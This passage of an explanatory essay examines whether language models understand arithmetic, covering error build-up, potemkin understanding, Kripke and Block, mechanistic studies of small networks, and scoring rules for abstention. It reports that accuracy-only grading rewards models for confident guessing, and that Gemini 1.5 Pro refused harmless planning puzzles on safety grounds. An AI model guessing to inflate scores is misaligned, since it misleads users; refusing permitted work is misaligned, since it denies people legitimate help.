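Versions of Qwen3 that reason before answering did not show the effect. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer in the record was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest this may be because training on whether the final answer is right weakens the models' tendency to continue a pattern, and because the models reason afresh at each turn, since the record leaves out their earlier reasoning.

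In a separate test, models received many words at once and had to return a single total. The longest list each could handle with at least 80 per cent accuracy varied widely among the leading systems of 2025.

| Model | Numbers added in one turn |
|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |

The experiment shows that accuracy can fall steeply even when a model already has the plan and the facts, but it is less clear whether having those amounts to having the procedure. When Sinha and colleagues tested the parts of the task separately, models were nearly perfect at looking up numbers and at adding two numbers, but had trouble keeping a total up to date. A critic could reply that keeping track is part of the procedure. Column addition also requires keeping track, in its case of carried digits, and Ebrahimi and colleagues found that small transformers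 often failed to learn a general way of doing it. The results with corrected records are the best answer to the critic, because a model that updates the total almost perfectly on turn 100 when it sees no earlier mistakes can keep track over that length. The smaller models did less well on that test, so the critic's reply still has some force for them.

### What would count against a slip

If defenders of this view can call any wrong answer a slip, no result could show that a model lacks a concept. The philosophers Millière and Rathkopf (2026) distinguish incapacity from failures due to auxiliary demands, meaning anything a task requires besides the ability being tested. But as *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) points out, a gap in performance does not by itself show whether incapacity or auxiliary demands caused it.

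The defence is worth taking seriously only when it makes predictions that could fail. One is that accuracy will recover once the obstacle is removed, without new training in the task. The experiment with rewritten records tested this. The simplest version of the slip hypothesis, a constant error rate, had already failed. Its replacement predicted that removing past mistakes would improve later answers, and it did. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) describes an even larger recovery. Rai and colleagues found that language models sometimes fail to balance brackets because unreliable internal mechanisms outweigh reliable ones, and strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 per cent.

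This defence doesn't always work. Firestone describes nine image-recognition networks that researchers trained to judge whether two shapes were the same or different. All of them did little or no better than guessing, although people find the task trivial. He accepts that the networks lack the ability, because he finds no other explanation for their failure. Human limits can't explain why people do better, and the networks had the same two possible answers as people.

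Recovered accuracy is weaker evidence of understanding when the remedy contains part of the answer. Suppose a pupil gets a long sum right only after the teacher tells her to write the numbers in columns. She could carry out the method but did not know that the problem called for it, and many teachers would count knowing when to use the method as part of understanding addition. The same objection applies to o3-mini, though less strongly, because the model had already explained the algorithm and only needed an instruction to use it.

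The pattern of errors is not a reliable guide either, because slips can produce the same wrong answer repeatedly, as a wrong rule would. In the running-total study, 184 of the 300 people gave the same wrong answer. A researcher who saw only those answers could easily conclude that they were following a faulty rule for carrying.

### Stating a concept without applying it

Defenders of this view often point out that models can describe the right method. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, found that such descriptions do not reliably predict what a model will do. In one example, GPT-4o correctly explained that an ABAB rhyme scheme rhymes alternate lines. It then offered "soft" as a rhyme for "out" when asked to fill in a poem with that scheme, but correctly said no when asked whether the two words rhyme.

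Mancoridis and colleagues argue that a few good exam questions are enough to test a person because people misunderstand concepts in a limited number of ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables, for example, will get every haiku wrong in the same way. They call a set of questions a keystone if no person could answer all of them correctly without understanding the concept. A model that passes a keystone and still misunderstands the concept has what they call potemkin understanding, after the sham villages of the Russian minister Potemkin. If models can do this, passing a human exam does not show that they understand the subject.

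Mancoridis and colleagues tested how often models fail to apply concepts they can define. They asked seven models to define 32 concepts from literature, game theory and the psychology of bias, and the definitions were correct 94.2 per cent of the time. The models then had to apply the concepts they had defined correctly, by classifying examples, producing new ones and editing existing ones. The reported failure rates were 0.55 for classifying, 0.40 for producing and 0.40 for editing. The classifying rate is twice the share of wrong answers, so that 1 represents guessing. The models therefore misclassified a little over a quarter of the examples.

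A critical forum post, *Let's look at another LLMs lack true understanding paper*, objects to this doubling because it makes the numbers look bigger. The post wrongly halves all three columns, since according to the paper only the classification values were scaled. Its other objections are stronger. One is that the study reports no failure rate for people, though Mancoridis and colleagues do give examples of mistakes that they think nobody who understood the concept would make. Another is that students memorise definitions they can't use, so a correct definition is doubtful evidence of understanding even in people.

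*Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) notes that psychologists have documented a similar gap in people with certain clinical profiles, who can correctly identify what someone else believes but fail to use that knowledge to predict what that person will do. This weakens the claim that no human would combine right and wrong answers in this way. It does not show that people fail as often as the models do, and the writer of the forum post doubts that they would.

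Mancoridis and colleagues anticipated the complaint about definitions. They simulated stricter keystones, which required a model to classify several examples correctly as well as define the concept, and then checked its answers to ten further questions. The results improved only modestly.

Mancoridis and colleagues also asked models to produce an example of a concept and, in a separate conversation, to judge whether the example fit the concept. GPT-4o's two answers conflicted about a third of the time. In a more general version, models wrote and answered new questions and then graded the answers. The researchers count every grading error as a sign of misunderstanding, reasoning that a grader who understood the concept would have graded correctly. A defender of the models' competence would not accept this, because a grader who understands a concept can still make a slip.

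Queloz and Beckmann read the rhyme example differently. GPT-4o explained the scheme and identified its own failure, so some mechanism behind its apparent understanding was working. In their view, a language model contains many partly independent mechanisms, and the ones that explain a rhyme scheme need not control the ones that write the poem. The replies alone can't show whether the mechanism needed for writing the poem was absent, inactive, misapplied or overridden by others.

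That reading leaves the model with some understanding, but it does little to support the claim that the failures are only slips. The tasks were short, so errors had few steps in which to build up. Longer reasoning did not help much either. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, had failure rates of 0.47, 0.39 and 0.52 on the three tasks, compared with 0.57, 0.38 and 0.36 for DeepSeek-V3, which does not. R1 did contradict itself less often, in about 2 per cent of cases compared with about 6 per cent for V3.

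A correct explanation of column addition is weak evidence that a model can add. The correct first steps in the running-total test are better evidence, because there the model was doing addition rather than explaining it, although a large enough table of stored sums could also produce correct single steps.

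## The view that only the internal mechanism can settle the question

Critics and defenders both argue from what a model writes. A third view is that no amount of written output can settle whether a model understands a concept, because very different procedures can produce the same answers. People who hold this view want to examine the computation inside a model to find out whether it really adds. Philosophers argued for this long before anyone could examine a language model's internal computation.

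### Plus, quus and a machine that stores conversations

In a 1982 book on Ludwig Wittgenstein, the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined a person who has never added a number as large as 57. When somebody asks her for 68 + 57, she answers 125. A sceptic objects that by "plus" she may always have meant "quus", which works like this:

$$x \text{ quus } y = \begin{cases} x + y & \text{if } x < 57 \text{ and } y < 57 \\ 5 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

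For smaller numbers, quus agrees with addition, so 12 quus 30 is 42 and 56 quus 56 is 112, but 68 quus 57 is 5. Every sum she has done fits quus as well as plus, so her past answers can't establish that 125 is the right way to continue.

Testing more sums would not help, because the sceptic can always propose a rule that differs from addition only beyond the sums tested. Bie and colleagues gave commercial models sums of up to 100 digits. A perfect score would be equally consistent with addition and with a rule that adds up to 100 digits and returns 5 after that. Nobody expects a model to follow that particular rule, but the table of three-digit sums is a less peculiar rule of the same kind.

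Examining the internal mechanism would not satisfy Kripke's sceptic either. If someone explains that she adds in columns and carries, the sceptic asks how she knows that "carry" never meant something different for larger numbers. A trained network is easier in one respect, because its parameters determine how it responds to any input it can take, but they don't determine which of its outputs are mistakes. A network that returns 5 for 68 + 57 could be computing addition badly, or correctly computing quus, which matches addition when both numbers are below 57 and otherwise gives 5. Critics and defenders of a model's understanding face the same choice when they argue about whether its errors are slips.

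In *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), the philosopher Ned Block argued against the idea that intelligence is just the capacity to reply sensibly to whatever anybody might type. He imagined a machine that stores every sensible conversation of a limited length. When a judge types a sentence, the machine randomly picks a stored conversation that begins with it and prints the next line. After the judge's second sentence, it does the same with the conversations that begin with all three lines. Claude Shannon and John McCarthy had described a similar machine in 1956.

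The machine would converse as sensibly as a person, but only by looking things up. Block concludes that it has no intelligence, and that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on the processing that produces it. He quotes Michael Dummett, who disagreed. Dummett thought that if a robot behaved in the ways essential to speaking a language, we would be as justified in saying it knew the language as we are with a human speaker, however different its internal workings were.

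Block accepts part of this. He argues that if Martians talked, traded and wrote journal articles as we do, it would be chauvinism to call them unintelligent because their minds worked quite differently. He claims only that some mechanisms, such as the stored list, rule intelligence out. On this view, a model doesn't have to add in columns to count as adding.

### How large the list would have to be

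An obvious reply is that nobody could build the machine. For addition, the size is easy to work out. There are $9 \times 10^{19}$ twenty-digit numbers, so a table with a row for every ordered pair of them needs

$$(9 \times 10^{19})^2 = 8.1 \times 10^{39}$$

rows. Leaving out pairs that differ only in their order would roughly halve this. Each answer has 20 or 21 digits and takes up about 70 bits, so the answers alone come to nearly $6 \times 10^{41}$ bits. A network with a trillion parameters of 16 bits each can hold $1.6 \times 10^{13}$ bits. Storing the table would take about $3.5 \times 10^{28}$ such networks.

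A model that reliably adds random twenty-digit numbers therefore can't be looking up whole sums. The numbers have to be random because a table could easily pass the test if its builder knew in advance which sums would come up. The 10,000 sums that Bie and colleagues used, together with their answers, contain only about 1.5 million digits, which would fit in less than a megabyte.

A tester can also rule out a lookup table by using a few very long inputs. The forum post *Ruling Out Lookup Tables* gives the example of 100 inputs that are each a billion bits long, with outputs of the same length. A plain table of these inputs and outputs needs at least 200 billion bits. If a much smaller program gets every output right, it isn't using such a table, though a compressed table might still fit.

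A machine that nobody could build can still be a counterexample to a definition of intelligence, so the size argument doesn't refute Block. It shows only that a real model that passes the test has something more compact than a list. Column addition and a set of shortcuts that works for most numbers of a certain size are both compact, so researchers have to examine a network's internal mechanism to tell which it has learned.

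### Arithmetic from many small rules

In *Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, Nikankin, Reusch and colleagues (2024) examined the internal workings of four open language models, including two sizes of Meta's Llama 3. Most of their detailed results come from the smaller, 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They gave the models short problems such as 226 − 68, with no number or answer above 1,000.

They first looked for the parts of the network that the answer depended on. They ran the model on a different problem, such as 21 + 17, and recorded one component's activity. Then they inserted that activity into the run on 226 − 68 and measured how much the model's answer shifted. A large shift meant that the answer depended on that component. By their measure, the components they identified accounted for 96 per cent of the model's performance. In the middle and late layers, they needed only about 200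 neurons (single units whose activity is one number) per layer, or 1.5 per cent of the total.

Most of these neurons responded to a simple pattern in the problem. One was active for subtractions with an answer between 150 and 180, and raised the model's score for answers in that range. Others responded to features such as whether the first number was even. On 226 − 68, several unrelated neurons each added a little to the score for 158, and together they made it the model's answer. Nikankin and colleagues matched 91 per cent of the most important neurons to patterns of this kind, and call the mechanism a "bag of heuristics". It is more general than a table of stored sums, but the heuristics work in parallel, whereas each step of column addition uses the carry from the previous step.

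A neuron may respond to a pattern without contributing to the answer, so the researchers also switched neurons off. When they switched off all the neurons for one rule, accuracy on problems that the rule covered fell by an average of 29 percentage points, from about 95%. Accuracy on other problems fell less.

Problems the model got wrong had more matching neurons, on average, than problems it got right, so its errors did not come from a shortage of rules. The neurons gave the correct answer slightly less support on the problems it got wrong.

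This is good evidence that the model did not add in columns, but weaker evidence that language models in general can't learn to. Llama 3 reads any number up to 1,000 as a single symbol, so it never receives the separate digits that column addition needs. Nikankin and colleagues say that models which read one digit at a time might give a different result. They also note that they chose the categories of rule by eye, and a network may organise its computation in ways that people don't recognise.

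The line between a bag of heuristics and an algorithm is also less sharp than it sounds. Suppose one rule narrows the answer to ten consecutive numbers and another gives the last digit. Together they determine the answer exactly, and if both worked for numbers of every size, the pair would be an algorithm. Llama's rules fell short of this because they sometimes failed, and the model made errors even on numbers below 1,000. Having many rules would not by itself disqualify them.

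### Two ways to add on a clock face

Researchers can describe smaller networks more exactly. A popular task for studying them is modular addition, or addition on a clock face, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, trained one-layer networks on a clock with 59 hours and found that the networks did not all use the same method.

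Some networks used the Clock, a method that earlier researchers had discovered. These networks represent each number as an angle on a circle, add the two angles and read off the number at the resulting angle.

Other networks used a method that Zhong and colleagues named the Pizza. It starts from the same circle but takes the midpoint between the two numbers. On a 12-hour face, the pairs 1 and 3, 12 and 4, and 10 and 6 all add up to 4, and their midpoints all lie on the line through 2, the centre and 8. Each possible answer has its own line through the centre, so the network can find the answer from the line nearest the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza a piece of pepperoni is on.

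This method has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle. 1 and 7 add up to 8, and 2 and 8 add up to 10, but both pairs have their midpoint at the centre, where all the lines meet.

That weakness gave the researchers a way to tell the methods apart. Each network gives every possible answer $c$ a score and picks the highest. For the inputs $a$ and $b$, the scores are

$$\text{Clock: } \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big) \qquad \text{Pizza: } \left|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\right| \cos\big(w(a+b-c)\big)$$

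where $w$ depends on how the network spaces the numbers around its circle. Both scores are highest when $c$ is the right answer. The extra factor in the Pizza score shrinks towards zero as the two inputs approach opposite sides of the circle, so a Pizza network should be less confident about pairs that are far apart on its circle. One of the networks behaved in this way. When Zhong and colleagues isolated one of its circles, the Pizza formula explained about 99 per cent of the variation in the scores, compared with about 75 per cent for the Clock formula.

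The network made up for the weakness by using several circles with different spacings, so that numbers opposite each other on one circle were closer together on another. It got 32.8 per cent of sums right with one circle and 91.4 per cent with three.

Which method a network learned depended on its design. Transformers have a component called attention, which selects the earlier parts of the text that each step uses. The Clock involves a kind of multiplication that attention can perform. The network with normal attention learned the Clock, and the one with attention held constant learned the Pizza.

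An accuracy curve could not have revealed any of this, because a 59-hour clock has only 3,481 possible sums and no larger ones to test. But researchers who have looked inside the networks disagree about what they found. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) proposes that the networks reach the same geometric result by different intermediate steps, rather than learning fundamentally different solutions. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) also argues for one shared procedure. It finds that both Clock and Pizza networks use an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders after division by several others.

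Knowing the mechanism may not settle the question. Two researchers can agree about everything a network does and still disagree about whether it uses the same algorithm as another network, because they differ over how much detail belongs to the algorithm.

### Finding the missing part of multiplication

Looking inside a network can also show why it fails. Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained small two-layer transformers to multiply two four-digit numbers without writing out any intermediate steps, in *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*

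Researchers trained two networks of the same design. They trained the first in the standard way, on 80,800 problems and their answers, and it got less than 1 per cent of problems right. The second network's examples also included the working at first, but the researchers deleted a little more of it at each stage of training until only the problem and the answer were left. This network got all 1,000 new problems right. Neither network wrote any working during the test.

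The first network still got about 81 per cent of individual digits right. It had learned the first digit of the answer and the last three, but never the four in between.

The middle digits are the hardest because they depend on the most earlier work. Number the digits from the right, starting at zero, so that $a_0$ and $b_0$ are the units of the two numbers. Each digit of the answer then comes from a running sum:

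$$\hat{c}_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j + \left\lfloor \frac{\hat{c}_{k-1}}{10} \right\rfloor$$

The second term is the carry from the previous column, which is zero for the units. The digit is the remainder when $\hat{c}_k$ is divided by 10. For 12 × 34, the units give 2 × 4 = 8. The tens give 2 × 3 + 1 × 4 = 10, so the digit is 0 and the carry is 1. The hundreds give 1 × 3 + 1 = 4, so the answer is 408.

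Bai and colleagues tried to recover these running sums from each network's internal activity using a simple formula, which was much more accurate for the successful network. That network's first layer combined pairs of digits and stored the results at different positions in the text, and its second layer retrieved the ones needed for each digit of the answer.

If the failing network lacked only the running sum, teaching it the running sum should let it succeed. The researchers trained another two-layer network on problems and answers alone, but added the goal of predicting the running sum at each digit. It reached 99 per cent accuracy. This is stronger evidence than the comparison of the first two networks, because it tests the explanation by adding the one thing that was supposed to be missing.

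In this case, low accuracy had already correctly indicated that the network that failed lacked the procedure. Accuracy could not show which part was missing, or that a network of the same size could learn the procedure.

*Why can't powerful AIs learn basic multiplication?*, the University of Chicago's plain-language account of the study, goes beyond the evidence when it concludes that a model trained in the standard way stays stuck however long it trains and however large it gets. The largest network in the experiment had 12 layers, and Bai and colleagues themselves cite the MathGLM work, in which a model with two billion parameters reached 95 per cent.

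The success is also limited because the networks were trained and tested only on four-digit numbers. The successful network may have a procedure that is correct only for that size, storing products in positions that suit eight input digits. The experiment does not show how it would perform with ten.

### Two ways to sort

In the October 2026 sorting study by Gatmiry and colleagues, networks that all sorted 16 numbers perfectly differed in accuracy on longer lists. The study also compares what happens inside a network with its accuracy on those longer lists.

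Each network had two layers, with one attention head in each. The numbers typically ran from 1 to 256, with no repeats. To write out the sorted list, the network had to find the next larger number at each step. One attention layer is enough for that, so the second was not needed. Each network trained on about 246 million random lists. The researchers kept the order of the training data the same and varied only the random starting values of the parameters.

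Gatmiry and colleagues then removed the second attention layer from each trained network. Some networks, which they call *single-stage*, still sorted perfectly. The rest, which they call *two-stage*, got almost every list wrong. Removing the first attention layer ruined every network's sorting.

Only the two-stage networks stayed almost perfect on longer lists, up to the longest possible one, which contains every number in the range.

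The difference comes from the gaps between neighbouring numbers in the sorted list. If a list has $K$ numbers drawn from 1 to $N$, the average gap is

$$\frac{N+1}{K+1}$$

With numbers up to 256, the average gap is about 15 for a list of 16 and about 2 for a list of 128. In a list of all 256 numbers, every gap is 1. The single-stage networks' weakness with close numbers stayed hidden at the training length of 16, where a random list consists of consecutive numbers only about twice in $10^{23}$ draws.

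In the two-stage networks, the first attention layer mostly handled small gaps and the second handled large ones. The researchers tested this by forcing each layer to attend to a number they chose. When the gap was large, redirecting the second layer nearly always changed the output to the chosen number, while redirecting the first had much less direct influence. For medium gaps, Gatmiry and colleagues suggest that the first layer supplies a rough upper limit, so the second has to search only a narrow range. On lists eight times the training length, the first layer of a two-stage network gave noticeable attention to about 3 numbers at each step, compared with nearly 9 in a single-stage network.

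Very small changes to the starting values decided which kind of network emerged. When both layers started with random values of the same typical size, 0.01, 26 per cent of networks became two-stage. Raising the second layer's values to 0.013 made every network two-stage, while raising the first layer's to 0.012 produced no two-stage networks. Theory suggests that transformers can learn to sort lists longer than those they trained on, but whether these networks did so depended on small differences in their starting values, which their accuracy on lists of 16 numbers did not reveal.

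### Simpler mechanisms and longer inputs

In sorting, the networks that used an extra layer did better on long lists than those with the simpler solution, although researchers often expect the simpler of two solutions to be more general. Gatmiry and colleagues then trained the same design to find the smallest number in a list, and the single-stage networks did better on longer lists.

Each kind of minimum-finding network had its own weakness. Two-stage networks had trouble when many numbers were close to the minimum, which happens more and more often as lists grow. Single-stage networks handled those lists better but were worse at lists with repeated numbers. Repetition may be a problem because each copy of a wrong answer attracts some attention. If the minimum has an attention score of $a_1$, and each of $n$ copies of the next number has a score of $a_2$, the minimum gets more attention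 than all the copies together only if

$$e^{a_1} > n e^{a_2}, \quad \text{or} \quad a_1 - a_2 > \log n$$

The margin therefore has to grow with the number of copies. The researchers hypothesize that the extra layer may help provide it.

The third task was to pay out an amount by always using the largest coin that fits. As in sorting, networks that relied more on the second layer tended to do better with more denominations, but the networks did not divide as neatly into two groups.

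Simplicity was therefore a poor guide to which networks would keep performing well. It was more useful to know which inputs a network handled badly and whether those inputs became more common as the lists grew. Longer tests reveal a weakness when they contain more of the inputs that trigger it, but they can miss other weaknesses. Networks trained on longer sorting lists became better at handling small gaps between numbers, but they failed abruptly when a gap was much larger than those in their training lists. Short lists with widely spaced numbers would expose that weakness better than long lists.

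### How much the inside of a network can settle

Most of these networks were tiny and did only one task. The Llama models were full language models, but the researchers studied them on problems with two short numbers and traced the mechanism on problems the models got right. None of these studies explains how a large commercial model adds two 100-digit numbers, the kind of case that started the argument.

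The explanations are also incomplete. Bai and colleagues call their own account of the successful network partial. An account that covers most of what a network does may be good enough for single steps. But the rare events it leaves out could cause most of the errors over a hundred steps, and the accuracy curve would then depend on behavior that nobody has explained.

Findings about one design may not carry over to another. When Gatmiry and colleagues gave each layer two attention heads, every network in one set did not need its second attention layer, yet all of them sorted long lists well. In networks with four layers of one head each, those that needed only the first attention layer again failed on long lists, and those that used more succeeded. But the clear division between small and large gaps did not reappear.

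This also shows that the claim that *only* the mechanism can settle the question is too strong. Removing a layer divided the networks into two kinds, but their accuracy on longer lists showed which kind was more general. Someone who had only the removal test and assumed that two-stage networks always do better would have been wrong about finding the minimum and about the networks with two heads. Examining the mechanism is most useful when it suggests which inputs to try next.

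Even a complete account of a network would not settle whether its mechanism amounts to understanding, because researchers have no agreed test for that. Block's argument rules out the stored list, and his Martian example is a warning against ruling out a mechanism just because it is unfamiliar, as the Pizza algorithm is, but neither establishes what would be enough for understanding.

Whether a network has a genuine algorithm is a narrower question. A reasonable standard is that someone who knows the mechanism should be able to predict which inputs the network will get wrong, including inputs no one has tried. The sorting study came close to meeting this standard. Once the researchers knew that small gaps caused the errors, they could write a list of 16 numbers that a network would sort incorrectly despite its perfect record at that length.

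## Four ways to score a refusal or a hedged answer

Researchers have to score a model's answers before they can argue about what those answers show, and a reply that commits to no answer has no obvious score. Researchers use four conventions. They count such a reply as wrong, put it in its own category, give it zero in a scheme where wrong answers lose points, or count it as a success. The table applies each convention to four replies to 4,786 + 1,358, which is 6,144.

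| Reply | Abstention is wrong | Own category | Wrong answers lose 3 points | Abstention is a success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "6,144" | 1 | correct | 1 | 1 |
| "5,144" | 0 | incorrect | −3 | 0 |
| "I don't know" | 0 | not attempted | 0 | 1 |
| "6,144, or possibly 5,144" | 0 or 1 | any of the three | 1, 0 or −3 | 0 or 1 |

The hedged answer in the last row has no fixed mark, because graders treat such replies differently.

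### Counting an abstention as wrong

Ordinary accuracy scores "I don't know" as zero, the same as a wrong answer. This suits anyone who needs the answer, such as a payroll clerk asking for a total, because a refusal leaves them without it. It also means that no model can raise its score by refusing, and the grader never has to decide whether a vague reply is a refusal.

This scoring encourages guessing, because a guess can never score worse than an abstention. As *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows, a model with a chance $p$ of being right scores $p$ points on average for answering and none for abstaining, so answering has the higher expected score however small $p$ is. The paper compares two hypothetical models with the same knowledge, and the one that always guesses scores higher than the one that admits when it is unsure. Since developers choose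 between models partly by such scores, Kalai and colleagues argue that this kind of marking helps hallucinations (plausible falsehoods stated with confidence) persist. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they reviewed gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth gave partial credit, though its marking guide suggests that the reply could still score lower than a fair answer with some falsehoods in it.

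*Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up article in Nature, compares two real models, OpenAI's o4-mini and GPT-5-mini, on SimpleQA. o4-mini has slightly higher accuracy, but it answers almost everything and is wrong more than three quarters of the time. GPT-5-mini makes far fewer errors because it often abstains.

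This incentive is much weaker in arithmetic. A blind guess on a four-option multiple-choice question earns a quarter of a point on average, as Ravikumar (2026) points out for the MMLU benchmark in *The Missing "I Don't Know"*. A blind guess at a twenty-digit sum earns practically nothing, so a model gains by answering only if it has done a good part of the work. The bigger problem with this convention in a test of long addition is that a zero does not show whether the model tried the sum.

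### Giving abstentions a category of their own

SimpleQA's three-way marking avoids that loss because readers can calculate any of the other scores from the three counts, which they can't recover from accuracy alone. Ravikumar wants the benchmarks that rank new models to adopt three-way marking and to publish both abstention rates and measures of how well a model's confidence matches its results.

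But people who rank models want one number. The Nature article notes that SimpleQA's accuracy often serves as the headline figure, although the test's creators did not intend that. A common compromise is the harmonic mean of accuracy and selective accuracy. With $C$ correct answers, $W$ wrong ones and $N$ questions, it simplifies to

$$F = \frac{2C}{N + C + W}$$

This restores the incentive to guess. Suppose a model answers one more question instead of abstaining, with a chance $p$ of being right. On average that adds $2p$ to the top of the fraction, and it adds 1 to the bottom, so $F$ rises whenever $p$ is greater than $F/2$. A model with a lower $F$ therefore gains more from wild guesses. On the SimpleQA Verified figures given earlier, $F$ is about 0.28 for Claude Opus 4 and 0.56 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Claude would have gained by guessing wherever it had more than a 14 per cent chance of being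 right, and Gemini wherever it had more than 28 per cent.

A single category can also put very different replies together. Ravikumar separates several things that researchers call abstention:

- declining because confidence in the answer is too low
- refusing because a safety policy rules out the natural reply
- giving part of an answer when the rest is unknown
- a formal "I don't know" function, which appears in a mathematical theorem about systems that reason consistently

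He would give a model credit for declining only if the reason is low confidence, and would leave safety refusals to safety tests. The distinction matters for tests of understanding too. Gemini 1.5 Pro refused the Mystery Blocksworld problems on safety grounds, which tells us nothing about whether it could plan. If a model stops partway through a long sum after getting twelve columns right, we have some evidence about whether it can add.

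### Taking points off for wrong answers

The third convention puts a price on mistakes. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong answer loses $L$ points. A model with a chance $p$ of being right then expects $p - (1-p)L$ points for answering. To make answering pay only above some threshold $t$, the examiner sets $L = t/(1-t)$, and the expected score becomes

$$p - (1-p)\frac{t}{1-t} = \frac{p-t}{1-t}$$

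This is positive exactly when $p$ is greater than $t$.

For $t = 0.75$, the penalty is 0.75/0.25 = 3 points. A model that is 80 per cent likely to be right expects 0.8 − 0.2 × 3 = 0.2 points and should answer. At 70 per cent it expects 0.7 − 0.3 × 3 = −0.2 points and should abstain. (The 2025 paper by Kalai and colleagues prints the penalty for this threshold as 2, but its own formula gives 3, as does the Nature article. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at two thirds.)

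The same rule appears on other scales. In the experiment in the Nature article, a correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns $t$ and a wrong answer earns 0. Terven and colleagues give $1-t$ for a correct answer, $-t$ for a wrong one and 0 for an abstention. Anyone can convert one scale into another by shifting and stretching the marks, so the best policy is the same on all of them. The version that Terven and colleagues use has a convenient average:

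$$\text{average score} = \text{coverage} \times (\text{selective accuracy} - t)$$

A model therefore beats one that never answers only if it is right on more than a share $t$ of the questions it answers.

Changing the threshold can also reverse a ranking. With a penalty of 1 point ($t = 0.5$), the SimpleQA Verified figures give Gemini 2.5 Pro an average of 0.12 points per question and Claude Opus 4 0.03. With a penalty of 3 points, Claude averages −0.30 and Gemini −0.76, so both would have scored higher by never answering. The comparison is a little unfair, since neither model was told of a penalty.

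Examiners penalized people's wrong answers long before anyone tested language models. Kalai and colleagues list as examples India's JEE, NEET and GATE examinations, the contests of the Mathematical Association of America, and earlier versions of the American SAT, AP and GRE tests. A typical aim is to remove the benefit of blind guessing. On a question with five options, a penalty of a quarter of a point sets $t$ at 0.2, a blind guesser's chance of being right. A pupil who can rule out one option has a chance of 0.25 and still gains by guessing. A penalty of 3 points requires much more confidence.

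The engineering version dates from 1970, when C. K. Chow, as Terven and colleagues note, formalised the trade-off between errors and rejections for machines that recognise patterns. Such a machine can reject an input instead of classifying it. If a rejection costs $r$, an error costs $e$ and a correct classification costs nothing, the machine should classify only when $(1-p)e$ is less than $r$, or

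$$p > 1 - \frac{r}{e}$$

In the scheme with a 3-point penalty, an abstention scores 1 point less than a correct answer and a wrong answer scores 4 points less, so the threshold is again 1 − 1/4 = 0.75.

Kalai and colleagues added two proposals to this old idea. The first is to state the scoring rule in the question itself, because the right penalty depends on the use and a model can't adjust to a penalty that isn't stated. For example, a made-up acronym does less harm than a made-up capacity limit for a lift. The second is to put such rules into the benchmarks people already use for rankings, because separate tests of hallucination rarely get much attention.

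The Nature article includes an experiment on what this would change. Four leading models of 2025 answered SimpleQA's questions with and without a safeguard, in which the model answers twice and abstains if its answers disagree. When the questions included no scoring rule, the safeguard reduced errors but also lowered accuracy for all four models (from 0.71 to 0.61 for Gemini 3 Pro), so a developer who looked only at accuracy would have rejected it. When the questions included a stated penalty of 1, the safeguard raised all four models' scores (from 0.46 to 0.55 for Gemini).

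The main objection to penalties is that the score combines the ability to answer correctly with the ability to judge whether an answer is likely to be correct. A model that adds well but is badly overconfident on hard sums can score below a model that adds poorly but declines the sums it would probably get wrong. That is reasonable in a test of whether people can rely on a system, but it makes it hard to tell from the score whether the system can add. The threshold is also somewhat arbitrary, and Kalai and colleagues concede that real users rarely state one.

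### Whether models follow a rule they have been told

In the same experiment, all four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, but not enough. With penalties of 3 and 9, each model scored below zero, so always abstaining would have scored higher. The models may have applied the rule but overestimated how likely their answers were to be correct, or they may have barely applied it. The abstention rate alone does not show which explanation is right.

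In *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026), Moon, an independent researcher, tried to separate them in smaller models. Moon tested four open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters, each at three stages of later training, for a total of 12 versions. They answered short factual questions under the scoring rule from the Nature article. In some runs Moon added one line: "Reply with only your answer, or with 'I abstain'." The table shows how often the models abstained on average over 500 questions.

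| | No scoring rule | $t = 0.5$ | $t = 0.75$ | $t = 0.9$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without the extra line | 4% | 24% | 20% | 19% |
| With the extra line | 54% | 93% | 91% | 92% |

A model that followed the rule would abstain more often as $t$ rose, but raising $t$ from 0.5 to 0.9 slightly lowered abstention in both rows. The extra line had a clear effect, raising abstention from 20 to 91 per cent at $t = 0.75$. Abstention with the line was already so high that it had little room to rise, but without the line it fell despite having plenty of room.

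Moon also compared the models' decisions on the same question at different thresholds. A model with fixed confidence in its answer should never decline at a low threshold, where a mistake loses 1 point, and then answer at a higher one, where it loses 9. The models' decisions broke this pattern on 13.5 per cent of questions on average, and on 40 per cent in the worst case. Moon acknowledges that the stated threshold might have changed how confident the models were.

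The models might have failed to follow the threshold because they couldn't judge how likely their answers were to be correct, so Moon ran a further test that supplied this information. The model saw its earlier answer, a stated probability that it was correct, and the scoring rule, then chose whether to give the answer. On a measure where 0 means ignoring the threshold and 1 means following it exactly, the 12 versions averaged 0.037. Two larger models, Qwen3-14B and Phi-4, did better, scoring 0.46 and 0.31. But in the runs with the extra line, where they had to judge their own answers, raising the threshold from 0.5 to 0.9 increased their abstention by only about 3 percentage points.

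A separate program can apply the threshold when a model doesn't. Moon had each model rate whether its answer was correct, adjusted the ratings using questions with known answers, and withheld every answer that fell below the threshold. Coverage then fell as it should, from 46 per cent at $t = 0.5$ to 17 per cent at 0.75 and 4 per cent at 0.9. But the adjustment did not always work on new material. When Moon fitted it on one set of trivia questions and applied it to another, the results at 0.75 were worse than with the extra line alone.

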